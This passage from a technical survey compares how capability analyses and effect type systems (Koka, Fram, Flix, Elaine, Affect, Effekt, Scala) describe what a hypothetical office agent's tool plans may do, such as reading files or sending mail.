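Google's *Caveats*, a page in Capslock's documentation, describes two kinds of false positive. In the first, a function reads a file only if one of its parameters is true, but a caller that always passes false still gets the `FILES` capability, just as `save_draft` got the label `mail`. The second involves interfaces, which let a Go program call a method on a value without knowing its exact type. Capslock determines which types the value might have, but may include some that never occur in the chain of calls it reports. When a package starts another program or uses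 reflection that the analysis can't follow, Capslock lists that as a separate capability.

Figures for Go are incomplete. McClintock and Dethridge report in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* that 9% of Go packages have an indirect dependency that uses `os/exec`, the library for starting other programs. Fewer than 2% of version updates add a capability. Google's site for information on open-source packages, deps.dev, shows one module with five capabilities that come only through its dependencies, including arbitrary execution and direct system calls.

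An example in Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* shows how little a full list rules out. An ordinary project with 45 packages has eleven capabilities, including five of the six found in a piece of malicious code from a 2022 attack. Programmers who use such lists to spot changes seem to have the same problem. The pkg.go.dev documentation for a checker based on Capslock advises most projects to ignore the "noisy" capabilities `FILES`, `NETWORK`, `REFLECT` and `RUNTIME`, but files and the network matter most for an office agent.

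Cesarano and colleagues also compared Capslock with their recorded runs. Capslock analyzed 1,344 packages across the five programs, and the workloads never used 1,056 (79%) of them. Those packages might run under another workload, so the capabilities Capslock reported for them may be real but unused, or false positives. Capslock also missed packages that did run, including 282 in Kubernetes, typically because the program reached them through reflection or plugins.

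For Java, Amusuo, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *ZTDJAVA*, made a similar comparison for 103 dependencies of nine applications. They searched the code for calls to sensitive functions, then ran the applications and recorded what the dependencies did:

| Operation | Dependencies that could perform it | Dependencies that did |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | 46 | 4 |
| Write files | 46 | 1 |
| Run shell commands | 15 | 0 |
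| Use the network | 6 | 0 |

Only 5 of the 113 abilities found in the code showed up in the runs. A study of JavaScript packages, *You Can Run But You Can't Hide* (2023), found a similar surplus by comparing the capabilities available to 200,000 packages with those the packages required. The median package didn't need 78.82% of them. The figure rose to 96.56% when the study counted individual functions instead of whole modules, because a module counts as needed even if the package uses only part of it. The file module, for example, has 101 members, and a program that only writes a file needs one.

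*What's in a Package?* (Rahman, Paramitha and colleagues, 2024) shows that small programs often have short lists of effects. Of 30,772 versions of Java packages, 50.2% called no sensitive function, and only 2.6% used more than ten of 15 capabilities. Including dependencies multiplied the average number of sensitive calls by 2.3, but calls related to HTTP fell from about 15,000 to 4,400. Some packages call an interface that the web server will implement later, and the analysis dropped those calls when it found no implementation. A row variable would have kept a place for the effects of those calls.

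Rust has tools but no comparable figures. *Crustify* (2026) describes cargo-scan, which reports effects at each call site. Harvey's *Measuring Least Privilege* presents an experimental Rust version of Capslock that analyzes whole programs. This version can't yet distinguish a system call that changes the state of the machine from one that only checks whether the output goes to a terminal.

Most of these comparisons can't distinguish false labels from idle ones, because they compare what the code could do with what it did in particular runs. Rahman and colleagues come closest to counting the false ones. They repeated their analysis of 34 packages with a method that ignores types the program never creates, and about 97% of the findings remained. The other 3% were false, but the true share may be higher because the more precise method also overestimates what programs do. In the wider set of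 1,210 packages, five of Java's reflection functions received 32.4% of the sensitive calls. Each of those calls has only one possible target, so both methods treat it the same way. An analysis has more chances to go wrong when an agent keeps its tools in lists and passes them around as callbacks.

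## Sets, constraints and Boolean formulas as finer descriptions

Koka mixes the effects of two callbacks because a row has only one variable for them to share. Other languages treat effects as sets, which can contain any number of variables, so each callback can have its own. This makes types more precise but inference harder.

### Why a row holds only one variable

Koka's inference requires every solvable equation between rows to have a most general solution. If a row could contain two variables, some solvable equations would not have one. For example, `e1 ∪ e2 = {fs_read, net}` has nine solutions, none of which is most general.

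A variable `x` that stands for a single label causes the same trouble. The equation `<x | e> = <fs_read, net>` has two solutions, because `x` could be either label and `e` would contain the other.

*Deciding not to Decide* shows what this rules out with a function that opens a file, passes it to a callback and then closes it. With rows, its type might be

`with_file : (string, file -> <fs_read | e> ()) -> <fs_read | e> ()`

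This type allows the callback to store the open file somewhere, so that other code tries to use it after `with_file` has closed it. To prevent this, the type can give each file its own effect variable, `x`:

`with_file : (string, forall x. file<x> -> {x, e} ()) -> {fs_read, e} ()`

Every use of the file now has the effect `x`. This variable has no meaning outside the callback, so no other code can use the file. The callback needs both `x` and `e`, which fit in a set but not in a row.

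With sets, `fallback` can have a variable for each callback:

`fallback : (() -> e1 a, () -> e2 a) -> {e1, e2} a`

The difficulty is how a checker can infer such types when their equations may have many solutions.

### Constraints stored in the type

In 1991, Pierre Jouvelot and David Gifford proposed leaving equations between effects unsolved and storing them in a function's type. In 1992, Jean-Pierre Talpin and Jouvelot replaced the equations with subeffecting constraints, such as `e1 ≤ e2`.

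*Deciding not to Decide* adapts their method for Fram, a language with handlers. The checker first infers ordinary types and then works out the effects:

1. It creates a new variable for each unknown effect.
2. At each call, it takes the union of the call's three effects, as in Park's rule.
3. If a call passes a function as an argument, it records that the function's effects must fit within those the parameter allows.
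4. When a definition names a function, it stores the remaining variables and constraints in the function's type. Each use of the name gets a fresh copy of both.

For `fallback`, this gives the type above without any constraints. In `get_page`, the wrapper around `read_file` requires `{fs_read} ≤ e1`, and the wrapper around `web_get` requires `{net} ≤ e2`. The smallest solution gives the whole call the effects `{fs_read, net}`.

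Constraints remain in the type if a tool passes its callback on to a function with a restricted parameter. Suppose that `run_tonight` puts a callback in the office calendar to run in the evening, when the agent may only send mail:

```
run_tonight : (() -> {mail} ()) -> {calendar} ()

fun now_or_tonight(now, f)
  if now then f() else run_tonight(f)
```

The checker gives `f` the effect `e`. The call `f()` adds `e` to the effects of `now_or_tonight`, and `run_tonight(f)` adds `calendar` and the constraint `e ≤ {mail}`. The result is

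```
now_or_tonight : (bool, () -> e ()) -> {e, calendar} ()
                 where e ≤ {mail}
```

A call has the effects `{mail, calendar}` if its callback sends mail, and only `{calendar}` if the callback is pure. The checker rejects a callback that reads files. Without the constraint, the type would have to include `mail` for every call, even one with a pure callback. Koka rejects this definition for the same reason it rejects `finish`, which is that it can't open the row of a parameter. If the programmer renames `f`, Koka accepts the function but gives every call both labels.

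Storing arbitrary constraints can hide mistakes. A library function might have the impossible constraint `{mail} ≤ {}` in its type, but the error would appear only when somebody used the function. Fram therefore stores only upper bounds on a type's own variables, such as `e ≤ {mail}`. These always have a solution, since the variables can be empty.

Fram's designers also found a way to avoid stored constraints, but it needs up to 2ⁿ effect variables for a type with *n* arrows, which they consider impractical for real programs. The limit is eight variables for the type of `fallback`, which has three arrows, and 1,024 for a type with ten.

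### Boolean formulas

Another approach is to extend the language of effects until every solvable equation has a most general solution. If effects can use intersection and difference as well as union, the nine solutions of `e1 ∪ e2 = {fs_read, net}` become instances of one. With `S` for `{fs_read, net}` and two new variables, `x` and `y`, it is

```
e1 := S ∩ x
e2 := (S \ x) ∪ (S ∩ y)
```

For example, if `x = {fs_read}` and `y = {}`, then `fs_read` is in `e1` and `net` is in `e2`. If `x` and `y` both equal `S`, each callback has both labels.

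Finding such solutions is called Boolean unification. In *Polymorphic Types and Effects with Boolean Unification*, Madsen and van de Pol (2020) used it for Flix, a functional language that runs on the Java platform. Their version tracks only whether code is pure. An effect is a formula that is true for pure code and false for impure code, so `fallback` has the effect `e1 ∧ e2`, which is true only if both callbacks are pure.

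The algorithm goes back to George Boole in 1847 and eliminates one variable at a time. Suppose that a plan runs `fallback(f, g)` as a separate process. Flix requires such a process to be impure, because a pure one would do nothing useful. The checker must therefore solve `e1 ∧ e2 = false`:

1. It replaces `e1` with false, which turns the left side into `false`, and with true, which turns it into `e2`.
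2. At least one of these two results must be false, or no value of `e1` would work. The first always is, so `e2` can have any value.
3. It sets `e1 := x ∧ ¬e2`, where `x` is new.

If `g` is pure, then `e2` is true and `e1` must be false, so `f` is impure. If `g` is impure, `f` can be either. For an equation between two formulas, the algorithm combines them into one formula that is true exactly where the two differ, then requires that formula to be false.

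Boolean formulas can also make one callback's type depend on another's. Suppose that a tool merges two loops, so that it calls `f` and then `g` on each item instead of finishing all the calls to `f` first. If `f` asks for approval and `g` sends mail, the merged loop sends the first message before anyone has approved the second. Merging the loops can't change the order of effects if at most one callback is impure, which Madsen and van de Pol express like this:

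```
merged : (list<a>, a -> e1 b, b -> (¬e1 ∨ e2) c)
         -> (e1 ∧ e2) list<c>
```

If `f` is impure, `e1` is false, so `¬e1 ∨ e2` is true and `g` must be pure. If `f` is pure, the formula reduces to `e2`, and `g` can be pure or impure. Rows can't express this restriction.

Lutze, Madsen and colleagues (2023), in *With or Without You*, replaced these truth values with sets of labels. Flix can now describe the office agent's tools in the same detail as the other languages:

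| Language | Type of `fallback` | Effects of the file-reading callback in `get_page` |
|---|---|---|
| Koka | `(() -> e a, () -> e a) -> e a` | `fs_read`, `net` |
| Fram | `(() -> e1 a, () -> e2 a) -> {e1, e2} a` | `fs_read` |
| Flix | `(() -> e1 a, () -> e2 a) -> (e1 ∪ e2) a` | `fs_read` |

All three languages give `get_page` the effects `fs_read` and `net`, so a user who looks only at the whole plan sees no difference. The separate variables help if a tool returns one of its callbacks, as `probe` does, because the returned function keeps only its own effects. Even with separate variables, effects in branches that never run still count. Flix's documentation page *Effect System* describes a program that prints a greeting if 1 equals 2, which Flix treats as impure.

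Flix at first had no subeffecting, which made it stricter than Koka in this respect. *Qualified Types with Boolean Algebras* (Lee, Starup and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task list that receives two functions. The first prints the current user's name and has the effects `{Env, IO}`, while the second prints the current hour and has the effects `{Time, IO}`. The first function fixes the list's effects as `{Env, IO}`, so Flix rejects the second. Programmers had to work around such errors with explicit casts. The paper adds limited subeffecting, which lets a function's type include extra effects where the function is defined. This made all 47 such casts in Flix's standard library unnecessary.

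### Excluding an effect from a callback

Many functions need to restrict their callbacks. Madsen and van de Pol counted 355 functions that take callbacks in Flix's standard library, of which 58% accept both pure and impure callbacks, 35% require pure ones and 7% require impure ones. But requiring a pure callback is often too strict when only one particular effect would do harm.

With set difference, a type can exclude just that effect. The tool `quietly`, which refuses callbacks that send mail, gets the type

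`quietly : (() -> (e \ {mail}) a) -> (e \ {mail}) a`

If the callback reads a file, the checker must solve `e \ {mail} = {fs_read}`, and `e = {fs_read}` is a solution. If the callback sends mail, the equation is `e \ {mail} = {mail}`, which has no solution because the left side cannot contain `mail`. The surrounding plan may still send mail, because Flix takes the union of the effects of consecutive lines. In Links, this required a polymorphic parameter.

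Like the flag in Links, this type accepts a callback that uses the new tool `post_chat`. Intersection can exclude new tools too. If `L` is the set `{fs_read, fs_write, net, approve}`, the type is

`quietly : (() -> (e ∩ L) a) -> (e ∩ L) a`

A callback that posts to a chat would need `e ∩ L = {chat}`, which is impossible because `chat` isn't in `L`. Koka's closed row rejects the same callbacks, but it gives a call that only reads a file all four labels, while here that call has only `fs_read`.

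Difference also describes handlers without duplicate labels or flags:

```
catch_errors : (() -> e1 a, exception -> e2 a)
               -> ((e1 \ {exn}) ∪ e2) a
```

`catch_errors` removes `exn` from the effects of `action` and then adds whatever `on_error` may do. Changing `e2` to `e2 \ {exn}` in both places would require an `on_error` that never throws.

Two callbacks can restrict each other in the same way. If `f` has the effects `e1` and `g` has the effects `e2 \ e1`, the two sets of effects can't share a label. A tool that runs both callbacks at once could use this to prevent them from both writing files.

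Lutze and colleagues prove that a program never performs an effect that its type excludes. They also identify 59 code fragments that need this kind of restriction to work correctly.

### Longer types and slower checking

These types are harder to read than Koka's. A reader of `merged` has to work through the cases of `¬e1 ∨ e2` to see which callbacks it accepts. The same restriction can also be written in different ways, since swapping the two callbacks' formulas gives an equally general type. Flix also puts formulas in its error messages. When a program adds a blocking function to a task list that excludes such functions, it reports "Unable to unify the effect formulas: 'Block' and '(~Block) & ef'". A person or model repairing a plan would have to work out that `~` means "everything except" and `&` means intersection.

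Fram gives programmers only union because its designers found Flix's range of operations too complicated for their purposes. But inferred constraints can still be long, which makes types unwieldy and slows down checking at each use. According to *Deciding not to Decide*, simple rules can usually shorten or remove these constraints. *Let Generalization, Polymorphic Recursion, and Variable Minimization in Boolean-Kinded Type Systems* (Zullo, 2026) develops methods for reducing the number of variables in Boolean types.

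Boolean unification is NP-hard, and each step of Boole's algorithm can double the size of a formula. Madsen and van de Pol tested whether this happens in practice on Flix's standard library, which had 10,017 lines and 1,007 functions, and on several larger programs:

| Measure | With effects, compared with ordinary types |
|---|---|
| Size of the solutions found during inference | 1.0 to 1.15 times |
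| Time for type inference | 1.4 times on average, mostly 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Total compilation time | about 1.1 times |

For example, inference for the function that applies a callback to every element of an array took 126 microseconds instead of 62. These results depend on simplifying the formulas at every step, because without that the compiler ran out of memory on almost any program.

*Fast and Efficient Boolean Unification for Hindley-Milner-Style Type and Effect Systems* (Madsen, van de Pol and colleagues, 2023) describes a faster method that raised the compiler's speed from 8,580 to 15,917 lines per second. With this method, effects added 16% to inference time and less than 7% to total compilation time, so checking time is unlikely to be an obstacle for plans of a few dozen lines. However, the 2020 measurements cover only the distinction between pure and impure code, so they don't show how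 formulas grow when an agent has dozens of labels.

### A function without a principal type

Flix's types are still principal if equivalent formulas count as the same type. Fram loses this property because it combines subeffecting with polymorphic callbacks whose effects the programmer can leave out. The earlier function `check`, which *Deciding not to Decide* calls `g`, is an example. It computes `h(audit(h))`, where `audit` accepts callbacks that read files. The annotation on `h` introduces `e` but does not fix its position. If the checker puts `e` on the arrow of `h`, callers can pass only pure functions, because the callback must have this type for every `e`, including the empty set. If the checker puts `fs_read` there instead, callers can also pass functions that read files, but the outer call to `h` adds `fs_read` to the effects of `check`.

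Fram postpones the choice by giving `h` a type with two unknowns:

`h : forall e. string -> {c, e if p} string`

`c` stands for effects other than `e`, and `p` is a Boolean that is true exactly when `e` is on the arrow. The type for pure callbacks has `c = {}` and `p = true`, and the type for callbacks that read files has `c = {fs_read}` and `p = false`.

The call `audit(h)` requires `c ≤ {fs_read}`. This is an upper bound, so Fram can store it in the type of `check`. Fram can't store constraints on `e` there, because `e` has no meaning outside the type of `h`, so it turns them into statements about `p`.

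Suppose a plan calls `check` with a callback of type `forall e. string -> {e if q} string`. The call is valid if `{e if q} ≤ {c, e if p}` for every possible `e`. If `q` is true, `e` is on the left and must also be on the right, so `p` must be true. If `q` is false, the left side is empty and `p` can have either value. The constraint is therefore equivalent to `q ⇒ p`, which doesn't mention `e`.

Other uses of `h` can require `p` to be false. If `check` also passed `h` to a function that requires an argument of type `forall e. string -> {fs_read} string`, the checker would add `p ⇒ false`. If `q` were also true, no value of `p` would satisfy both formulas, and Fram would reject the program.

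After reading the whole program, the checker passes the collected formulas to a SAT solver, which looks for truth values that make them all true. This problem is NP-complete, but Fram's designers found the formulas from real programs easy to solve. Interactive sessions are harder because later input can rule out a value that works so far. Fram therefore fixes a variable early only if it has just one possible value. An agent that writes and runs its plan a few lines at a time would face the same difficulty.

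Balik, Jedras and Polesiuk (2026) discovered in *Remarks on Algebraic Reconstruction of Types and Effects* that polymorphic callbacks also caused errors in the 1991 algorithm. For example, the algorithm accepts a function that takes a parameter `f` and returns a new function, which passes `f` callbacks with any effect `e`. It should reject this function, because `f` has one fixed type and can't accept callbacks with every possible effect. The algorithm also rejects some valid programs. Jouvelot and Gifford had published proofs that it was sound and complete, but the proofs left out several of the faulty cases. Talpin and Jouvelot's method doesn't have these errors, because it has no polymorphic callbacks. The designers of Fram checked the proofs for their algorithm with Rocq, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

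## Operations that take plans as arguments

The office agent's higher-order tools, such as `retry` and `for_each`, finish calling their callbacks before they return. Other tools pass a callback to separate code, which may run it later, somewhere else or more than once. These tools are harder to type because the callback's effects may happen outside the handlers that surround the call.

### Calling a plan and handing it over

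Suppose that the agent gets three new tools:

- `schedule(plan)` runs a plan in the evening.
- `parallel(p, q)` runs two plans at the same time.
- `after_approval(plan)` runs a plan once a person has agreed to it.

`retry(f)` is an ordinary function whose body calls `f`, so `f` runs inside whatever handlers surround the call to `retry`. The new tools are operations, which have no body. An operation passes its argument to the nearest handler for it, along with the continuation, which is the rest of the calling plan up to that handler. The handler's code determines what happens to both. For example, a handler for `schedule` can put the plan it receives as an argument in a queue and resume the continuation immediately.

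Higher-order operations take computations as arguments. Van den Berg and Schrijvers (2023), in *A Framework for Higher-Order Effects & Handlers*, list several kinds. Scoped effects separate the code inside an operation from the code after it, parallel effects run computations side by side, and latent effects defer a computation. `schedule` is latent. `after_approval` is scoped if the surrounding plan waits for the answer, and latent if the plan continues without waiting.

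### A plan that escapes its handler

In the following program, `test_mail` is the test handler that writes messages to a file instead of sending them. `approvals` handles `after_approval` by asking a person and then running the plan:

```
approvals(fn()
  test_mail(fn()
    after_approval(fn() send_mail(address, text))))
```

The call to `send_mail` appears inside `test_mail`, but `after_approval` passes the call to `approvals` as an unevaluated function. `approvals` runs that function outside the test handler, so a real message is sent.

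Suppose that `after_approval` had the label `gate` and a type like that of `retry`:

`after_approval : (() -> e ()) -> <gate | e> ()`

The innermost call would have the row `<gate, mail>`. `test_mail` would replace `mail` with `fs_write`, and `approvals` would replace `gate` with `approve`. The whole program would have the row `<fs_write, approve>`, which wrongly rules out mail.

*Hefty algebras* (Van der Rest and Bach, 2026) traces the problem to a rule of handlers. When a handler meets an operation it doesn't handle, it still applies to the continuation but not to the operation's arguments. The first theory of handlers avoided the problem by allowing only plain data, such as numbers and Booleans, as arguments. *Handling Higher-Order Effectful Operations with Judgemental Monadic Laws* (Yang and Wu, 2025) explains that this restriction also avoided a circular definition, because the meaning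 of a computation depends on its operations, whose arguments could otherwise be computations themselves. Most later languages dropped the restriction, an approach Yang and Wu call "quick-and-dirty". The argument's type must then state its effects independently of where the call appears.

Tang and colleagues show what this involves with `fork`, an operation that starts a new process. In the report's notation, a first version is

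```
effect coop
  fork(plan : () -> <coop> ()) : ()
  suspend() : ()
```

This is sound, but a forked plan can only fork and suspend. It can't read a file or send mail. To allow other effects, the label needs an effect variable:

```
effect coop<e>
  fork(plan : () -> <coop<e> | e> ()) : ()
  suspend() : ()
```

Here `e` stands for the effects available where the handler runs the plan. Tang and colleagues designed their type system to work mostly without effect variables, but `fork` needs one because it stores a computation to run under different effects from those available where the programmer wrote it.

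The same change repairs `after_approval`. Leaving aside the label for the question to the person, the types become

```
after_approval : (() -> e ()) -> <gate<e>> ()
approvals      : (() -> <gate<e> | e> a) -> e a
```

In the example, `mail` is now part of `gate<e>`. `test_mail` removes `mail` only from the row itself. The copy inside `gate<e>` remains, and `approvals` adds it to the row of the whole program, which correctly shows that the program may send mail.

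The new types have two drawbacks. All the plans that go to one handler share `e`, like functions in a list, so each plan also gets the others' labels. Labels can also contain other labels. If `schedule` has the label `sched<e>`, a plan that only schedules a message has the row `<sched<mail>>`, and a user who forbids `mail` has to look inside `sched` to find it.

The library for asynchronous tasks in *Affect* (van Rooij and Krebbers, 2025) has the same kind of variable. Its `async` operation starts a task and returns a promise, which other code can use to wait for the result. The promise's type includes the tasks' effects because the promise stores computations waiting for the result. The row for `async` is also recursive, since a task may start further tasks.

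### Keeping the handler around the plan

An effect variable corrects the effect row, but the test handler still doesn't intercept the message. Scoped operations solve this by changing how handlers treat the computation inside the operation.

*A Calculus for Scoped Effects & Handlers* (Bosman, van den Berg and colleagues, 2023) gives each scoped operation two computations, one inside its scope and one that follows. Its main example uses an operation `choose`, whose handler tries both true and false and collects the results, and a scoped operation `once`, which keeps only the first result from its scope. A program calls `choose` inside `once`, then again outside it. The correct results are (true, true) and (true, false). If `once` were an ordinary operation, the second `choose` would move into its scope and only (true, true) would remain. In the same way, an approval for one message could cover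 everything the plan does afterwards.

When a handler meets a scoped operation it doesn't handle, it now wraps itself around both computations. With braces for the scope, the test program changes like this as it runs:

```
test_mail { after_approval { send_mail(a, text) }; rest }

after_approval { test_mail { send_mail(a, text) } }; test_mail { rest }
```

`approvals` therefore receives a plan that still has the test handler around it, and no real message goes out.

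This makes handlers harder to write. The handler for `choose`, for example, turns a number into a list of numbers, but the code after the scope still expects a single number. Bosman and colleagues therefore require every handler to have a clause that connects the scope's result to the code after it. The clause might run that code on every number and join the resulting lists, or run it on only the first number. Handlers must also be polymorphic in their result type, because the scope may return a Boolean while the whole program returns a pair. The calculus has Koka-style rows, a proof of type safety and a prototype that infers types.

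Yang and Wu instead have each handler define how to run one computation after another. Most languages can't check that such a definition obeys the usual laws, such as the law that the grouping of steps makes no difference. Yang and Wu prove that programs obey these laws anyway, as long as the language doesn't also require that handling two steps together give the same result as handling each separately and then combining the results.

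Scoped operations don't cover `schedule`, because they can't defer a computation. Van der Rest and Bach propose a more general method, called elaboration, which translates higher-order operations into ordinary ones before handlers deal with the result. In their example, a program prints "Hello" and then " world!" inside an operation that should replace "Hello" with "Goodbye". The same program gives different output under two elaborations. One collects the whole output before checking it, finds no exact match and prints "Hello world!". The other checks each piece and prints "Goodbye world!".

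Diepraam (2023), in *Elaine*, builds a language around this idea. The names of higher-order effects end in an exclamation mark, and `after_approval` might look like this:

```
effect Gate! {
  after_approval!(()) ()
}

let ask_first = elaboration Gate! -> <approve> {
  after_approval!(plan) {
    if ask_person("Run this plan?") { plan } else { () }
  }
};
```

Elaine doesn't evaluate the argument first, so `plan` stands for the code itself. The elaboration puts this code where the operation was, which keeps it inside any surrounding `test_mail`. It also removes `Gate!` from the row and requires `approve`, so a plan that sends a message after approval ends up with the row `<approve, mail>`. The programmer doesn't need to write an effect variable in the signature of `after_approval!`.

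Elaine is a prototype whose programs can't interact with the operating system. It also lets programmers elaborate parts of a program separately. The theory of hefty algebras doesn't cover this, and Diepraam leaves the exact meaning of separate elaboration to future work. For practical use, there is *heftia*, a Haskell library based on the same theory, according to its Hackage page.

### Catching the wrong operation

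A handler can also catch operations that the programmer meant for another handler. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a function `asList` runs a callback and collects every number it yields into a list. A careless type would be

`asList : (() -> e ()) -> e list<int>`

This type allows a callback that yields text for some outer handler. `asList` catches the text and tries to put it in a list of numbers. The correct type mentions the operation that the function handles:

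`asList : (() -> <yield<int> | e> ()) -> e list<int>`

A callback that yields text no longer fits, because its row has `yield<string>`.

The type can't help if both operations carry the same kind of data. This function looks for a file and throws an exception to leave the loop as soon as it finds one:

```
fun find_file(paths, wanted)
  catch_errors(
    fn()
      for_each(paths, fn(p) if wanted(p) then throw(p))
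      "none",
    fn(err) message(err))
```

Suppose that `wanted` calls `load` to search each file for the word "invoice". If `load` throws the exception "damaged file", `catch_errors` catches it and `find_file` returns "damaged file" as if it were a path. Koka accepts the program and correctly infers that no exception escapes:

`find_file : (list<string>, string -> <exn | e> bool) -> e string`

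Leijen's `inject`, which makes exceptions skip the nearest `catch`, solves the problem. Its type is

`inject : (() -> <exn | e> a) -> (() -> <exn, exn | e> a)`

The programmer changes the condition in the loop to

`if inject(fn() wanted(p))() then throw(p)`

Leijen suggests giving each exception a level number, which `inject` raises by one and `catch` lowers by one. A `catch` handles only exceptions at level zero. The exception that contains the path is at level zero, so `find_file` catches it. The one from `load` is at level one, so it passes through to the caller. The new type has `exn` in the result:

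`find_file : (list<string>, string -> <exn | e> bool) -> <exn | e> string`

This `exn` label is false if `wanted` never throws. Tang and colleagues use a similar construct, `mask`, for a search function that yields its answer. `mask` doesn't require the callback to have the label, so a version for exceptions would give both `wanted` and the whole call the row `e`. The caller then couldn't tell from the type that `find_file` uses exceptions internally.

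### Using a file after it is closed

`with_file` closes its file when the callback returns, so a callback can cause trouble by keeping the file:

```
val file = with_file(path, fn(f) f)
read_line(file)
```

The remedy from *Deciding not to Decide*, a separate effect variable for each file, relies on a rank-2 type, in which a parameter has a `forall` of its own. With a result type `a` added, it is

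`with_file : (string, forall x. file<x> -> {x, e} a) -> {fs_read, e} a`

The caller of `with_file` chooses `a` and `e`, but neither can contain `x`. This decides which callbacks the checker accepts:

| Callback | What would have to contain `x` | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| `fn(f) read_line(f)` | nothing outside the callback | yes |
| `fn(f) f` | the result, `file<x>` | no |
| `fn(f) fn() read_line(f)` | the result, `() -> {x} string` | no |
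| `fn(f) schedule(fn() print_page(read_line(f)))` | the label `sched<{x, print}>` in `e` | no |

The last callback returns no file, but it gives the scheduler a plan to run in the evening that uses the file. The effect variable in `sched<e>` lets the checker detect this. If `schedule` had a plain label that left out the plan's effects, the checker would accept the callback.

A rank-2 type also lies behind Koka's automatic removal of `st<h>`, the label for local state. The compiler inserts a call to `run`, to which Leijen gives the type

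`run : (forall h. () -> <st<h> | e> a) -> e a`

Koka rejects `run(fn() ref(1))`, which tries to return a newly created memory cell, because the cell's type mentions the region `h`.

### Sending the same mail twice

A handler may resume a continuation more than once, which repeats everything the plan does after the operation. For example:

```
fun invite(address)
  val day = if choose() then "Monday" else "Tuesday"
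  send_mail(address, "Meeting on " + day)
```

If the handler for `choose` tries both answers, it resumes the plan twice, and the guest receives two invitations for different days. The plan contains only one call to `send_mail` and no loop. Its row contains `mail` whether the handler resumes it once or twice.

Affect, the type system of van Rooij and Krebbers, marks each operation as one-shot or multi-shot. The handler of a one-shot operation receives the continuation as an affine function, which it can call at most once. If `choose` is one-shot, a handler that tries both answers doesn't type-check. OCaml 5 enforces the same limit at run time, so the program would stop with an error at the second attempt, after the first invitation had gone out.

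If `choose` is multi-shot, Affect accepts the handler and both invitations go out. The mark on `choose` doesn't limit how often a plan may call `send_mail`. To get that protection, the programmer can pass `invite` an affine function for sending the message:

```
fun invite(send)
  val day = if choose() then "Monday" else "Tuesday"
  send("Meeting on " + day)
```

Affect now rejects `invite`, because code that follows a multi-shot operation must not use an affine value. Van Rooij and Krebbers call this restriction the capturing condition. Without it, a multi-shot handler could resume a one-shot continuation twice by repeating the code that calls it.

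The condition also complicates the types of higher-order functions. Consider a function that calls `f` and then returns `x`:

```
fun first_do(f, x)
  f()
  x
```

If `f` performs a multi-shot operation, the handler may return `x` twice. The function is therefore safe if all the effects of `f` are one-shot, or if the program may use `x` any number of times. Each condition leads to a different type, and neither type is an instance of the other. Affect combines the two types with a variable that stands for "at most once" or "any number of times". The function that loops over a list needs the same variable, because a multi-shot operation on the first element may cause the loop to process the second element twice.

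Schedulers store continuations in memory, where a program could normally read them repeatedly. Affect lets a program take an affine value out of a memory cell only by putting another value in its place, so a scheduler can keep a suspended plan for later but can't resume it twice.

Van Rooij and Krebbers proved in the proof checker Coq that no well-typed Affect program resumes a one-shot continuation twice. They chose "at most once" over "exactly once" because some handlers, such as those for exceptions, never resume the plan. Affect can therefore prevent a second invitation, but it doesn't guarantee that the first is sent.

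## Effect polymorphism without effect variables

Koka, Links, Eff, Fram and Flix all treat an effect as something a computation does, so the type of `for_each` needs a variable for its callback's effects. Other languages treat an effect as something a computation's context allows. They can usually omit the variable, but some of its problems reappear when a tool returns or stores a callback.

The difference is visible in the typing rules. In Park's `Γ ⊢ e : τ ! ε`, the effect ε is a result that the checker works out from the expression. The other languages use a statement like

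`Γ ⊢ e : τ @ E`

where the checker knows E before it looks at *e*. E contains the ambient effects, the ones that the surroundings allow. The checker passes E inwards to the parts of the expression and reports an error if one of them needs a label that E lacks. A call to `send_mail` is fine if E is `{fs_read, mail}`, but not if E is `{fs_read}`.

`for_each` calls its callback in the same surroundings in which the plan called `for_each`. If the plan may read files there, the callback may too, and the type doesn't have to connect the two with a variable. Here is Koka's type next to those of four systems that leave the variable out:

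```
Koka:    (list<a>, a -> e b) -> e list<b>
Frank:   List X -> {X -> Y} -> List Y
Effekt:  def for_each[A, B](items: List[A]) { f: A => B }: List[B] / {}
Scala:   def for_each[A, B](items: List[A], f: A => B): List[B]
Modal:   []((list<a>, a -> b) -> list<b>)
```

### Hidden variables and capabilities

Frank is a research language built around handlers. Its type for `for_each` does contain a variable, but the programmer doesn't see it. Lindley, McBride and McLaughlin (2016), in *Do Be Do Be Do*, explain that the compiler treats such a type as shorthand for

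`List X -> {X -> [e]Y} -> [e]List Y`

The braces mark a function passed as a value. The compiler creates one new effect variable for each signature and inserts it wherever the programmer has left out the effects. Omitted effects therefore mean "whatever the surroundings allow", and a programmer who wants a pure function has to ask for one explicitly.

`fallback` has the type `{X} -> {X} -> X` in Frank. Both callbacks share the hidden variable, so the type doesn't show which effects belong to which callback, as in Koka. Frank also doesn't infer effects, so if a function uses `for_each` to mail a list of customers, its signature must include the mail label, or the compiler rejects it. Tang and colleagues call the hidden variable fragile because it can appear in error messages. When a programmer forgets a label, Frank may report `cannot unify effects e and yield, £`, although neither `e` nor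 `£` appears in the program.

Effekt, another research language, uses capabilities, which are values that a program must hold to perform an effect. Its developers at the University of Tübingen describe an effect type as a list of the capabilities that a computation requires from its context. A function that sends mail might look like this:

```
def notify(text: String) { mailer: Mailer }: Unit =
  mailer.send("director", text)
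```

A handler creates the capability `mailer`, which the compiler can pass implicitly. The final `/ {}` in the type of `for_each` means that `for_each` requires nothing from its context beyond what `f` uses.

A capability only works while its handler is running. If a handler could return a function that uses `mailer`, the plan might call that function after the handler had finished. The *Captures* page of Effekt's documentation gives this as the reason functions in Effekt are second-class, which means a program can pass them to other functions but can't return them or store them in data without an extra step.

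Capabilities also solve the problem in `find_file`, where a handler caught an exception from the callback `wanted` and returned "damaged file" as a path. Tang and colleagues point out that each operation in Effekt goes to one particular handler. `wanted` would throw its exception with a capability from `find_file`'s caller, so the handler inside `find_file` wouldn't catch it.

Scala 3 has an experimental feature called capture checking, which tracks the capabilities that a value holds. Odersky, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues (2022) note in *Scoped Capabilities for Polymorphic Effects* that `map` keeps the type it has in ordinary Scala. A function of type `A => B` may hold any capabilities, while one of type `A -> B` holds none. `for_each` has no effects of its own, but a call to it requires whatever capabilities its arguments require. The checker determines these from the callback at each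 call.

This keeps callbacks apart. If the office agent holds the capabilities `files` and `web`, the two callbacks in `get_page` have these types:

```
fn() read_file(path)    : () ->{files} String
fn() web_get(address)   : () ->{web} String
```

The braces after the arrow contain the capture set, which is the set of capabilities the function may use. `fallback` accepts both callbacks without changing either type, and the whole call requires `files` and `web`.

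### Absolute and relative modalities

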